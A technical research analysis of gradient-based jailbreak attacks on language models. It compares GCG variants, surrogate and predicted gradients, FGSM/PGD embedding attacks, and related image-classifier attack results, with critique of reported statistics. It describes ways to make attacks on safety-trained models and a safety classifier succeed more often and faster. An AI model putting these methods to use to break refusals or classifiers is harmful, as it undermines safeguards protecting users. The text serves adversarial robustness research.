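This hypothesis most naturally explains the difference between the predictors. The one trained on JailbreakBench had the higher success rate on both benchmarks, as expected if its training prompts yielded a more effective shared direction. The FGSM result is harder to explain. If the coordinates of b are roughly normally distributed, sign(b) has a cosine of about 0.8 with b, so a strong shared direction should still be effective when FGSM discards the magnitudes. Yet the predicted gradient succeeded on only 4% of JailbreakBench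 prompts under FGSM.

Attacking every prompt with b alone would test whether the shared direction is sufficient, and subtracting b from the predicted gradient would test whether it is necessary. A random vector of the same length should serve as a control. Ciosek and colleagues compared only the true gradient and the two predictors, so their results don't show how often a random perturbation of length 0.25 would break a refusal.

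### Succeeding without a higher score

In the embedding-level attacks, the score is the sum of the logits of a fixed target continuation. A surrogate gradient might raise this sum less than the true gradient does but weaken the refusal more. In that case, the score would be a poor proxy for the judge's criteria.

Some attacks on language models score well on the objective they optimize but still fail. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) points out that GCG relies on the assumption that forcing the first few tokens of a reply determines the rest. In Li and colleagues' strongest attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 87% of suffixes made the model produce the exact target phrase, but the HarmBench judge counted only 68% as successes. So on at least 19 of the 100 requests, the model produced the target phrase but the attack failed.

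Loss and attack success can also agree closely. *Claudini* (2026) compared two attacks designed by AI agents with three existing methods on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On queries not used to develop the attacks, the success rate rose as the loss fell across all five methods, from 30% at a loss of 1.23 to 80% at a loss of 0.23. The target in that test included the classifier's final verdict, so making the model produce it amounted to success. In a jailbreak, the target is usually only the opening of the reply.

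Measuring the score after each attack step would distinguish these explanations, and it takes one forward pass per prompt. If the surrogate leaves the score higher than the true gradient does, its advantage comes from the score's nonlinearity, and smoothing or a more even spread over tokens could explain it. If the surrogate leaves the score lower but succeeds more often, success depends on something the score doesn't measure. A shared direction could produce either result. Ciosek and colleagues report success rates, speed, cosine similarity and sign agreement for the experiment with the two predictors, but not the change in score, so their results can't separate these cases. Several of the causes may also act together.

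### Modified gradients in attacks on images

Researchers attacking image classifiers had already found that a deliberately inaccurate gradient can be useful. Their work relied on skip connections, which many deep networks have. Each block of such a network adds the output of a module R to the block's own input:

zₘ₊₁ = zₘ + Rₘ(zₘ).

In a network with skip connections, part of the gradient travels back through each module and part bypasses it. *Skip Connections Matter* (2020) introduced the skip gradient method, which multiplies the part that travels through each module by a decay factor γ below 1. It tested the resulting attacks on ten other networks and reported large improvements in transfer.

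*On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of that work, describes the experiment behind the idea. The researchers used 5,000 images to compute attacks on one network, ResNet-18, and tested them on another, VGG19. When they removed the gradient through the last two modules of ResNet-18, success on VGG19 rose from 52.52% to 62.10%. Using only the skip connections lowered success, because too little information about the input remained.

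The goal was to attack a second network whose gradient the attacker didn't have, so this experiment measured success on that network, not cosine similarity to the first network's true gradient. Guo, Li and Chen pursued the same goal in 2020 with linear backpropagation, which computes the backward pass as if some of a network's nonlinear functions were absent.

### Li and colleagues' changes to the backward pass

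Li and colleagues applied this idea to a model whose true gradient they could compute. GCG uses the gradient to estimate how the loss would change if one token replaced another, but the estimate is often poor over a distance as large as that between two tokens' embeddings. They compared this error to the mismatch between two networks in a transfer attack. If the gradient reflected the effect of replacements exactly, they argued, GCG would need to try only the top-ranked replacement at each step, whereas by default it tries 512 candidates.

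The researchers first halved the gradient through every attention and feed-forward module in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers with one of each. Each module on a path therefore halves that path's contribution to the gradient, so a path through three modules counts for 1/8 as much. On the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, the share of suffixes that produced the exact target rose from 54% to 72%, and the ASR rose from 38% to 62%. When they instead reduced the gradient through the skip connections, both rates fell to 0%.

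To explain the improvement, Li and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradient through each module and the gradient through its skip connection. Averaged over 100 examples, it was negative in most blocks, so the two parts partly cancelled each other. They did not report the cosine between a surrogate and the true gradient, which is a different quantity. In an invented example of how the two relate, a single block has a skip part of length 1 and a module part of length 0.8, with a cosine of −0.5 between them. Halving the module part gives a gradient with a cosine of 0.90 to the original. The difference between the two gradients could become much larger over 64 modules.

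The researchers also ran a replacement test, because a negative cosine doesn't show which part is the better guide. They changed a random token in an adversarial prompt and recorded the output of each module and skip connection. They then inserted one of these outputs into a run on the original prompt and measured how much the loss changed. Inserting a skip connection's output changed the loss much more than inserting a module's. This is limited evidence that the skip connection's gradient is the better guide. A skip connection carries everything that the earlier blocks have computed, while a module contributes only one addition, so the skip connection would probably matter more whether or not its gradient was more reliable. A direct test would compare how well the original and modified gradients predict the ranking of token replacements by measured loss.

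The other change came closer to such a test. It replaces part of the gradient at a middle layer with a "directional guide", which is the change in a hidden state since the attack began. The researchers took this idea from another transfer attack on images, but copying it directly reduced GCG's exact matches from 54% to 44%.

Li and colleagues randomly altered tokens in an adversarial suffix and recorded the hidden states and the loss each time. They then projected the hidden states onto either the guide or the true gradient and correlated the projections with the loss. For whole layers, the correlation never exceeded 0.5 when they used the guide, but it exceeded 0.8 after layer 14 when they used the gradient. For individual tokens at the middle layer, the gradient gave the stronger correlation at the last token of the prompt, but the guide did at tokens of the target phrase. The researchers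 therefore used the guide only at the first token of the target phrase, which raised exact matches to 70% and the ASR to 59%.

In both versions, the direction that correlated better with the measured loss also produced the better attack. Cosine similarity to the true gradient could not have shown this, because the true gradient has a cosine of 1 with itself and would always rank first. The evidence is limited to two comparisons on one model, and the researchers chose the exact token partly by testing several to find the best.

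The table gives the ASR for single requests. "Reduced GCG" and the modified attacks try 20 candidates per step on the Llama and Mistral models and 160 on Phi-3.

| Model | Default GCG (512 candidates) | Reduced GCG | Halved module gradients | Directional guide | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44% | 38% | 62% | 59% | 68% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 40% | 33% | 43% | 48% | 52% |
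| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 92% | 74% | 88% | 80% | 93% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 61% | 59% | 64% | 61% | 68% |

The headline increase from 38% to 68% is measured against reduced GCG. Compared with default GCG, the gain is 24 percentage points on Llama-2-7B-Chat and only one on Mistral. On both models, the modified attack took 3 minutes per suffix instead of 85. Better gradients and more candidates can therefore partly substitute for each other.

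Li and colleagues also optimised universal suffixes on ten requests and tested them on the other 510. Over ten runs on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the average ASR rose from 26.68% with GCG to 60.32% with both changes. Individual runs ranged from 0.40% to 55.80% with GCG and from 35.22% to 86.86% with both changes, so a comparison of single runs could have favoured either method. On HarmBench the average rose less, from 56.90% to 69.35%.

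The modified gradients also produced lower losses and more exact matches, so the improvement did not come only from replies that the judge accepted despite a higher loss. This fits the explanation that the true gradient at the starting point poorly predicts the effect of a long step. But the modified gradients might affect an FGM attack differently, because FGM does not check the measured loss as GCG does.

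### Later tests of the two changes

*Claudini* later provided independent support for reducing the module gradients. It compared 33 existing attacks with equal computing budgets. Each attack tried to make the model output random ten-token targets, with no harmful request in the prompt. The strongest attack on Qwen2.5-7B was a version of Li and colleagues' method with reduced module gradients. On the targets used for development, its loss was 3.78 with the original settings and 1.70 after tuning.

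The directional guide has less support. When the AI agents built new attacks for the same task, one that included reduced module gradients reached a loss of 0.54, while a version that also used an extra loss term based on the guide reached 1.51. The agents tried more settings for the first attack, which may explain some of the gap. Their best attack on this task still mildly reduced the module gradients.

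The task may also have disadvantaged the guide, because Li and colleagues had tuned its position for affirmative openings, and a random sequence has no comparable first word. These tests also measured loss rather than jailbreak success. *Claudini* did measure success on the safeguard model, where the strongest existing method was an attack it credits to Li and colleagues, which succeeded on 47.5% of 40 queries.

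Comparisons of GCG variants across papers need some caution, because small differences in code can change the attack success rate (ASR). *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 100 HarmBench prompts and changed only details such as which tokens the search could use. The ASR differed by up to 14% between versions that used a system prompt, although all computed the gradient the same way.

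## Does sign agreement predict success better than cosine similarity?

The published evidence doesn't show that sign agreement predicts success better than cosine similarity, though it seems the natural measure for FGSM, which uses only the signs of the surrogate gradient. In experiments on image classifiers, the sign agreement needed for success varied with step size, and an attack with better sign agreement sometimes failed more often. For language models, Ciosek and colleagues at first proposed a threshold in sign agreement, then withdrew the claim. They report both measures for one experiment, where sign agreement is close to the value expected from the cosine alone and both measures favour the same surrogate on each benchmark.

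### The case for counting signs

Cosine similarity penalises a surrogate for wrong magnitudes that FGSM and sign-based PGD never use, while sign agreement ignores them.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly wrote down exactly how the number of wrong signs affects the attack. Suppose k of n signs are wrong. Let m₊ be the average magnitude of the derivatives whose sign is right, and m₋ the average for those whose sign is wrong. The slope of the loss along the sign vector is then

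slope = n · m₊ − (m₊ + m₋) · k.

If the two averages are equal, the slope depends only on k, so sign agreement completely determines the first-order gain. If they differ, weighted sign agreement is more exact.

They also tried using this relation in reverse, to calculate the number of wrong signs from the measured slope. This requires the two averages, which they estimated from a sample of coordinates. On a toy problem with 80 coordinates of equal magnitude, a search guided by the estimate found every sign after 22 queries. When the coordinates had two different magnitudes, the search took 51 queries and left four signs wrong. On problems with five or ten coordinates, the estimated count was sometimes off by half the number of coordinates. A count of signs therefore predicts the slope reliably only when the derivatives have similar magnitudes.

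### How many correct signs an attack on images needs

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) measured attack success when only some of the gradient's signs were correct. They computed the true gradient for each of 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, kept the correct sign for a chosen percentage of coordinates, and set the rest to plus or minus at random. They then took one FGSM step with ε = 0.05 on pixel values between 0 and 1. When they kept the correct sign for a random 20% of coordinates, the classifier got more than 60% of the images wrong.

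Half of the randomly set signs are right by chance, so the sign agreement in this case was about 60% rather than 20%. Such a sign vector has a cosine of 0.2 with the correct sign vector and at most 0.2 with the true gradient, so the result could also be stated as "a cosine of 0.2 is enough". When sign errors are spread randomly across coordinates, sign agreement and the step's cosine with the true gradient rise together, so this experiment can't show which is the better predictor.

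It does show that an attack may need little accuracy when the model is fragile. If a random 60% of the signs are right, the first-order gain is 20% of the true gradient's, the same as from a step with every sign right and ε = 0.01. Many of the images evidently had margins small enough to cross with a poor gradient and a large step.

The 60% rate may also include images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly repeated the experiment without such images. They dropped 208 of their 1,000 ImageNet photographs, but only 38 images from CIFAR-10 and 13 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

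Both papers also tested a version that assigns the correct signs to the coordinates with the largest derivatives, which gives a larger first-order gain for the same sign agreement.

Step size affects the result at least as much as sign agreement does. For CIFAR-10, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly used two limits on the perturbation. One let every pixel value change by up to 12 on a scale from 0 to 255. The other limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation to 127, so a step that changes all 3,072 values equally can change each by only about 2.3.

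- At 12 per value, getting the signs of the largest 30% of coordinates right caused about 70% of images to be misclassified. The sign agreement was about 65%.
- At 2.3 per value, a step with every sign right caused 68% to be misclassified.

A sign agreement of 65% thus worked about as well with a large step as 100% did with a small one. The first-order formula also implies that, even for a single image, any threshold for success applies only to a particular step size ε. For example, an image that needs 60% weighted sign agreement at one step size would need 70% at half that size and 100% at a fifth of it.

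### Tracking both measures during an attack

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also recorded sign agreement, cosine similarity, loss and success during several attacks. The attacks had no access to the gradient and could make up to 10,000 queries for each of 1,000 images per dataset. NES and Bandits estimate the whole gradient. Bandits, proposed by Ilyas and colleagues, saves queries by reusing earlier estimates and treating neighbouring pixels as blocks. ZO-SignSGD also estimates a gradient but keeps only its signs, while SignHunter searches for the signs directly.

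The table gives the share of ImageNet images on which each attack failed.

| Attack | Limit on the change to each pixel value | Limit on the length of the whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| SignHunter | 2% | 23% |
| Bandits | 7% | 11% |
| ZO-SignSGD | 23% | 52% |
| NES | 26% | 42% |

SignHunter and Bandits improved their sign agreement and cosine similarity as they made more queries. SignHunter generally improved faster, especially in sign agreement, and its lead was clearest on ImageNet under the limit on length. However, it failed about twice as often as Bandits in that setting.

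The likely reason is that SignHunter changes every pixel value by the same amount, while Bandits can make larger changes where the estimated derivative is larger. Under the limit on length, SignHunter can change each of an image's 268,203 values by only about 0.01. The comparison isn't a pure test of the two measures, because Bandits also uses blocks, which leave it with about 1/36 as many quantities to estimate.

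NES and ZO-SignSGD are a closer comparison because they differ mainly in whether the attack keeps the magnitudes. With a limit on the change to each pixel value, they failed equally often on MNIST (63%) and CIFAR-10 (37%), and nearly equally often on ImageNet. With a limit on the perturbation's length, ZO-SignSGD failed more often than NES on all three datasets (75% against 63% on MNIST, 80% against 67% on CIFAR-10, and 52% against 42% on ImageNet). The researchers tuned each attack separately, which may account for part of the gap. But the first-order formulas predict this pattern, because the magnitudes that a count of correct signs leaves out are useful when the attack can vary how far it moves each coordinate.

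High sign agreement is not always necessary either. Under the per-pixel limit, SignHunter fooled the MNIST classifier on every image, after about a dozen queries on average. By then it has tried flipping the whole sign vector, its halves, its quarters and some of its eighths. Each eighth covers 98 pixels, so the search has not yet been able to correct individual signs.

These quick successes also distort the recorded averages. Once an attack succeeds on an image, the plots use its last sign estimate for all later query counts. An attack that succeeds early is therefore recorded with low sign agreement on that image, while one that needs thousands of queries has time to improve its estimate. Comparing the final sign agreement of two attacks could make the more effective attack look less accurate.

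Ilyas and colleagues preferred a measure closer to cosine similarity. They defined the attacker's task as finding a vector of length 1 with the largest possible dot product with the true gradient, which ranks estimates for a given image in the same order as their cosine. In their tests on 10,000 ImageNet images, Bandits had a higher cosine with the true gradient than NES, both when the perturbation was limited at each pixel and when its length was limited. Bandits also failed on fewer images, 4.6% against 22.2% under the pixel limit and 15.5% against 34.4% under the length limit. The attack with the higher cosine therefore failed less often even under the pixel limit, where only the signs determined the step.

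### Mixing predicted and true gradients on language models

Ciosek and colleagues ran the main test of gradient quality on language models. They built a mixed gradient from the predicted gradient ĝ and the true gradient g:

g_mix = (1 − α) · ĝ + α · g.

At α = 0 the attack uses only the prediction, and at α = 1 only the true gradient. The experiment used FGSM with α at 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, and kept all other settings fixed so that only gradient quality would vary. Computing the true gradient g requires a backward pass, so the mixture is a diagnostic tool and saves no time as an attack.

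The table shows where each curve of attack success rate (ASR) against α starts and ends for two models on two benchmarks. The last column gives the difference as a number of prompts.

| Model | Benchmark | Prompts | ASR at α = 0 | ASR at α = 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 294 | 11.6% | 24.5% | 38 prompts |
| Llama-2-7B | HarmBench | 280 | 15.4% | 18.6% | 9 prompts |
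| Qwen2.5-3B | JailbreakBench | 50 | 4.0% | 22.0% | 9 prompts |
| Llama-2-7B | JailbreakBench | 50 | 0.0% | 6.0% | 3 prompts |

In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, the researchers interpreted these curves as step functions. A small share of the true gradient seemed to raise the ASR abruptly, and adding more made little difference. They proposed that an FGSM attack starts to work once sign agreement passes a threshold, and said this explained why cosine similarity is a poor proxy for success.

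The revised version drops this explanation. It says that the effect of mixing depends on the model and the benchmark, and that establishing a universal sign-agreement threshold would take more evidence. It describes the Qwen curve on JailbreakBench as less flat than the Llama-2 curve, and adds that each term's influence in the mixture depends on the length of its gradient. It now makes only the weaker claim that intermediate mixtures can be useful in some of the settings tested.

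The revised reading is better supported. Even a perfect step in the curves would not have shown that sign agreement is the better measure, because both measures rise together as α increases. Adding more of g to the mixture turns it towards g, so the cosine goes up. A coordinate with the correct sign keeps it, and one with the wrong sign flips once α · |gᵢ| exceeds (1 − α) · |ĝᵢ| and then stays correct, so sign agreement can't fall. The seven mixtures therefore have the same order under both measures, and a jump in ASR between two values of α would appear whichever measure ASR was plotted against.

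A whole benchmark would also show a threshold only if most of its prompts needed about the same sign agreement for the attack to succeed. If the prompts' thresholds are spread out, the success rate will rise gradually with sign agreement.

### Three prompts in fifty

The clearest example of a step was Llama-2-7B on JailbreakBench. The ASR was 0% with the predicted gradient (α = 0), 6% at α = 0.1, and 6% with the true gradient alone. But 6% is only three of the 50 prompts. If the true success rate were the same at α = 0 and α = 0.1, a difference at least this large would still occur fairly often (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.24).

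Fisher's test treats the two groups of prompts as independent, but both contain the same 50 prompts. A paired test uses only the prompts whose outcome changed. No prompt succeeded at α = 0, so exactly three changed, all in the same direction. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25, so allowing for the pairing doesn't make the evidence any stronger.

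The published confidence band makes the jump look more certain than it is. Ciosek and colleagues computed their intervals by bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed results. All 50 results at α = 0 were failures, so every new sample also consists of failures and the interval has zero width. An exact 95% interval for 0 successes out of 50 extends from 0% to about 7%, which includes the 6% observed at α = 0.1. At α = 1, the other end of the curve, the bootstrap interval for a 6% success rate is 0% to 14%.

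The two ends of the Llama-2 curve on HarmBench differ by nine prompts out of 280, and their intervals overlap widely, which leaves little room for a step. Qwen2.5-3B is the only model whose intervals at α = 0 and α = 1 are separate on both benchmarks. Better gradients do appear to help FGSM on that model, but this doesn't show whether the improvement comes at a threshold.

### How gradient length distorts the mixture

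The value of α doesn't by itself determine how close the mixture is to the true gradient. Suppose the predicted gradient has length 1, the true gradient has length L, and the cosine between them is c. Dividing the mixture by (1 − α), which doesn't change its direction, gives ĝ plus r units of the true gradient's direction, where

r = α · L / (1 − α).

The cosine between the mixture and the true gradient is then

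cos(g_mix, g) = (c + r) / √(1 + r² + 2cr).

The mixture's cosine depends only on r and c, so a longer true gradient has the same effect as a larger α. With c = 0.4, a weight of α = 0.1 and a true gradient of length 1, r is 0.11 and the cosine is 0.49. If the true gradient has length 10, r is 1.11 and the cosine is 0.86. The table extends this calculation to other weights and lengths.

| Length of the true gradient | Cosine at α = 0.1 | Cosine at α = 0.5 | Cosine at α = 0.9 |
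|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a length of 10, the gradient improves mostly between α = 0 and α = 0.1. A plot of ASR against α would then rise steeply at the left and flatten out, even if success increased smoothly with gradient quality. With a length of 0.1, the same relationship would produce a curve that stays low until near the right-hand end. The shape of a curve therefore isn't evidence of a threshold unless the lengths of both gradients are known.

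The length of the true gradient also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Multiplying the attack's score by ten makes the true gradient ten times longer. This doesn't affect FGSM with the true gradient, which uses only the signs, or the prediction, because Ciosek and colleagues rescale each token's gradient to length 1 before fitting the predictor. But it changes every mixture in between. A mixture that required α = 0.53 would then require α = 0.1.

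The imbalance is probably larger than this example suggests, because an imperfect regression on vectors of length 1 tends to predict shorter ones. In ordinary least squares, predictions with a typical cosine of 0.4 are typically about 0.4 long. With a true gradient of length 1 and α = 0.1, the mixture's cosine would then be 0.59 instead of 0.49.

True gradients also vary in length from token to token within a prompt. At a single value of α, the mixture may follow the true gradient almost exactly on one token and the predicted gradient on the next, while FGSM moves both tokens equally far. Rescaling both gradients to length 1 at every token before mixing would address this. Alternatively, plotting the ASR against the sign agreement measured for each mixture would test the threshold claim directly.

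### What signs add to the cosine

Sign agreement can improve on cosine similarity only if it contains information that the cosine lacks. If each pair of coordinates (gᵢ, ĝᵢ) again follows a two-dimensional normal distribution with mean zero, the cosine determines the sign agreement. With many coordinates,

sign agreement = 1 − arccos(cosine) / π.

The formula has a geometric explanation. Two normal variables with correlation ρ behave like the projections of a random point in the plane onto two lines that meet at an angle θ = arccos(ρ). The projections have opposite signs only when the point lies in one of two wedges, each of angle θ. These wedges take up 2θ of the circle's 2π, so the signs differ with probability θ / π.

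The formula gives 50% sign agreement at a cosine of 0 and 100% at a cosine of 1. The mixed gradients with cosines of 0.49 and 0.86 would have about 66% and 83% of their signs right.

Ciosek and colleagues report both measures for their FGM experiment on Qwen2.5-3B. They trained predictors on each benchmark and tested them on both. The table compares the reported sign agreement with the value the formula gives from the cosine.

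| Tested on | Predictor trained on | Cosine | Sign agreement from the formula | Reported sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | JailbreakBench | 0.43 | 64% | 64.5% |
| JailbreakBench | HarmBench | 0.37 | 62% | 61.3% |
| HarmBench | HarmBench | 0.39 | 63% | 61.0% |
| HarmBench | JailbreakBench | 0.33 | 61% | 59.4% |

The formula gives values within two percentage points of the reported sign agreement in every case, so the cosine alone predicts sign agreement fairly well. On HarmBench, the reported values are one to two points lower than the formula gives, which is more than rounding explains. This could mean that the predictors do somewhat better on large coordinates than on small ones, since large coordinates contribute more to the cosine. But the shortfall is about the same in both HarmBench rows, so it doesn't help distinguish the two predictors.

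On JailbreakBench, cosine similarity and sign agreement are both higher for the predictor with the higher success rate. On HarmBench, both are higher for the predictor trained on HarmBench, although the one trained on JailbreakBench succeeded more often, so choosing by sign agreement would have led to the same mistake as choosing by cosine similarity.

FGM doesn't reduce the surrogate gradient to signs, so this isn't a fair test of sign agreement. Any advantage under FGM should have gone to cosine similarity, so the failure on HarmBench is stronger evidence against cosine similarity than against sign agreement.

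A fair test would use FGSM and surrogates on which the two measures disagree. Ciosek and colleagues plot ASR against cosine similarity for predictors on Llama-2-7B and find a noisy relationship, but they don't plot ASR against sign agreement. If the coordinates of those gradients follow the formula as closely as those in the FGM experiment, that plot would look much the same, with the points spaced slightly differently along the horizontal axis and just as much scatter.

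## What happens to gradient errors over several attack steps?

A surrogate gradient that works fairly well for one attack step may be of little use for ten, because each later step starts from the point the earlier steps reached. When Ciosek and colleagues ran PGD on language models, extra steps greatly raised the success rate with the true gradient but hardly raised it with the predicted one. They suggest that prediction errors compound from step to step. The predicted gradient may also fail to match how the true gradient changes along the path, and a cosine measured only at the starting point can't detect that mismatch.

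### PGD with true and predicted gradients

The table gives the ASR on HarmBench. The prompts are those that each model refused before the attack.

| Model | Gradient | One step (FGSM) | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | True | 24.5% | 59.9% | 72.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Predicted | 11.6% | 17.3% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | True | 12.6% | 32.4% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Predicted | 6.8% | 6.5% | 3.9% |
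| Llama-2-7B | True | 18.6% | 41.4% | 49.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | Predicted | 15.4% | 15.7% | 15.4% |

On Llama-2-7B, attacks using the predicted gradient succeeded 83% as often as attacks using the true gradient with one step, but only 31% as often with ten. The 95% intervals for the success rates overlap widely at one step and are far apart at ten (44% to 55% for the true gradient, 11% to 20% for the predicted one). The one-step and ten-step attacks start from the same embeddings and use the same predictor, so the cosine at the starting point is identical and cannot predict this drop.

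Two-step attacks using the true gradient succeeded on 31.0% of prompts on Qwen2.5-3B, 16.5% on Qwen3-4B and 39.3% on Llama-2-7B. Two-step attacks using the predicted gradient succeeded on 7.5% of prompts on Qwen2.5-3B, which was worse than with one step, and 6.5% on Qwen3-4B, which was about the same as with one step.

The drop to 7.5% may come mostly from the step size rather than from prediction errors. Ciosek and colleagues tuned the PGD step size for a five-step attack, separately for each of the two gradients. The sizes they tried included one fifth and two fifths of the limit ε. If they used one of these for the two-step attack, it could move each coordinate by at most 40% or 80% of ε, whereas FGSM moves it by the full ε. The true gradient showed a similar dip on JailbreakBench, where its ASR on Qwen2.5-3B was 22% with one step, 10% with two and 40% with five.

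On JailbreakBench, attacks using the predicted gradient never succeeded on Qwen3-4B or Llama-2-7B, however many steps they took. With the true gradient, ten-step attacks reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 30% on Qwen3-4B and 26% on Llama-2-7B. On Qwen2.5-3B, going from one step to ten raised the ASR from 4% to 16% with the predicted gradient and from 22% to 60% with the true one. Each figure comes from only 50 prompts.

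Extra steps also take time. On Qwen2.5-3B and HarmBench, the predicted gradient produced 8.5 successful attacks per second with FGSM and 1.4 with ten-step PGD.

### Compounding error and drift

Ciosek and colleagues only "theorize" that compounding errors hold the predicted attack back, and they don't test it.

Gradient errors compound over several attack steps only if early errors make later gradients less accurate. A step in a partly wrong direction takes the attack to a worse point than it could have reached, but an accurate gradient at that point would still raise the score. Suppose each step along the true gradient raises the score by 1. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.4 at every step gains 0.4 each time, or 2 after five steps, which is still 40% of the true gradient's gain. If its cosine instead drops from 0.4 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and finally 0, the total gain is 1, or 20%.

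Drift could cause such a decline. Each attack step changes the embeddings, and therefore the hidden states the predictor uses, so after a few steps the input may be unlike anything in the training set. A poor prediction can then move the input even further from the training data.

Ciosek and colleagues added FGSM steps to the training data to cover inputs of this kind, trying settings from 0 to 30 steps per prompt. They recomputed the backward pass at every step, so these samples apparently lie on the path of an attack that uses the true gradient. An attack that uses a predicted gradient follows a different path, which the training data may not cover.

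The researchers can also give later samples less weight by multiplying it by a factor γ at each step. With γ = 0.7, the lowest value they tried, the tenth step has less than 3% of the starting point's weight. With γ = 1, all steps count equally. They chose γ and the number of training steps before they tuned PGD, so these values may not be best for long attacks.

Imitation learning, in which a program learns to act from recorded demonstrations, has the same difficulty. A common remedy is to let the trained program act, record the correct action in each situation it reaches, and retrain it. For gradient prediction, this would mean running PGD with the predicted gradient, computing the true gradient at every point along the way, and refitting the map.

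### A predictor that misses changes in the gradient

The predicted attack could also stop improving without any drift. The argument below is based on the geometry of the attack, and the experiments don't establish it.

FGSM and PGD both limit how far each coordinate can move, so the allowed region is a box around the original input. A full-size FGSM step ends at a corner of this box. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) points out that this step is the best perturbation in the box if the gradient is constant there. More steps would not help in that case. PGD can do better than FGSM only because the true gradient changes along the path and leads the attack to a different point in the box.

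Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments on image classifiers fit this account. As long as the network they trained on FGSM examples stayed nearly linear around each test image, its average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above its average loss under FGSM. Networks they trained on PGD examples forced into the corners of the box were as robust as those trained on ordinary PGD examples (50.6% against 50.5% accuracy under attack). They concluded that taking several steps to find a good corner is what matters.

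A small invented example shows how a surrogate can be perfect at the start and still gain nothing from more steps. Let the score be

S = a + 0.2b − ab,

where a and b start at 0 and must stay between −1 and 1. The true gradient at the start is (1, 0.2), so FGSM moves to a = b = 1, where the score is 0.2. PGD with five steps of 0.4 ends at a = 1, b = −1, where the score is 1.8. It changes course because increasing b lowers the score once a exceeds 0.2.

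If the surrogate gradient equals (1, 0.2) everywhere, its cosine with the true gradient is exactly 1 at the first of five PGD steps, but 0.87, 0.12, −0.20 and −0.20 at the next four. The attack ends at the same corner as FGSM.

A gradient predictor could behave similarly. Its smoothing might help with one long step, but it would also remove the information that makes further steps worthwhile.

On Llama-2-7B, the later predictions seem to have kept pushing towards the same corner, since the predicted gradient succeeded on 43 of 280 prompts with one step, 44 with five and 43 with ten. On Qwen2.5-3B, successes rose from 34 to 55 of 294 between one step and ten, so that predictor probably captured some of the changes in the gradient. On Qwen3-4B, they fell from 21 to 12 of 309. Drift explains this fall more easily than a repeated direction, which would only reproduce the one-step FGSM result.

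Two experiments would help separate the explanations. The first is to reuse the initial predicted gradient for all ten steps. If the ASR stayed the same, the later predictions would be contributing nothing. The second is to measure the predictor's accuracy along the path of the true-gradient attack. If the predictor were accurate there but inaccurate along its own path, drift would be the likely cause. If its accuracy fell on both paths, it would probably be failing to track changes in the gradient.

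### Errors that cancel and errors that repeat

The effect of errors over several steps also depends on whether they point in the same direction each time. Suppose the true gradient keeps its direction and the attack takes K equally long steps, each with a cosine of c to that gradient. If the errors are independent, they are nearly perpendicular to one another in a space with many dimensions. The cosine between the total displacement and the true gradient is then about

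c / √(c² + (1 − c²) / K).

If each step has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the true gradient and the errors are independent, the total displacement has a cosine similarity of 0.70 with the true gradient after five steps and 0.81 after ten. If the error is the same at every step, the cosine stays at 0.4. Movement along the true gradient adds up equally in both cases, but independent errors partly cancel, so more of the total displacement lies along the true gradient. When the attack limits the displacement's Euclidean length, ten steps with independent errors can therefore improve the attack objective about twice as much as ten steps with the same error.

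NES draws new random directions for every estimate, so its sampling errors are largely independent. A fitted map is deterministic and returns similar gradients for similar hidden states, so it is likely to repeat its errors at nearby points. So even if an NES estimate and a predicted gradient both have a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the true gradient at the starting point, attacks using the two methods could perform very differently over ten steps.

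Independent errors cancel usefully only if the true gradient changes direction slowly. Ilyas and colleagues measured this change along the paths of NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that gradients at successive steps typically had a cosine of about 0.9. Their Bandits attack can therefore reuse earlier estimates. The direction can still change a lot over a whole attack. If each turn were in a new, unrelated direction, the cosine between the first gradient and the one ten steps later would be about 0.35.

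How much the gradient changes per step also depends on how far the attack moves. *Boosting Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Gradient Priors* (2023) compared successive gradients on 50 ImageNet images, using an attack that uses only the classifier's predicted label. Its steps are large at first and smaller later. The gradients were not very similar from one step to the next for the first 50 steps, then became steadily more similar.

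### Measuring cosine at each step

The cosines that Ciosek and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-3B come from a one-step FGM attack, so they don't show how accurate the predictions were later in a PGD attack. A fuller test would run PGD with the surrogate and compute

cos(gₖ, ĝₖ)

at every point xₖ on its path. This takes one backward pass per step, which removes the speed advantage but is affordable in an evaluation. A falling cosine would show that the surrogate is losing accuracy. To find out whether errors repeat, the researcher would also have to compare the errors themselves from one step to the next.

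An attacker without gradient access can estimate the cosine from queries. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) describes an attack that estimates the cosine between the true gradient at the current input and a surrogate gradient from another model, then calculates how much weight to give the surrogate. If the weight is high enough, the attack uses the surrogate alone. Otherwise it mixes in a gradient estimated from further queries. By repeating the cosine estimate at each new input, the attack can stop relying on a surrogate that was accurate only at the start.

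### Comparing one-step and multi-step perturbations

Gomes proposed another cosine, between the perturbations that FGSM and ten-step PGD produce for the same image, both using the true gradient. It was meant to detect gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the network's gradients are a poor guide to finding them. A high cosine means that the gradient at the original image already points roughly to where PGD ends up.

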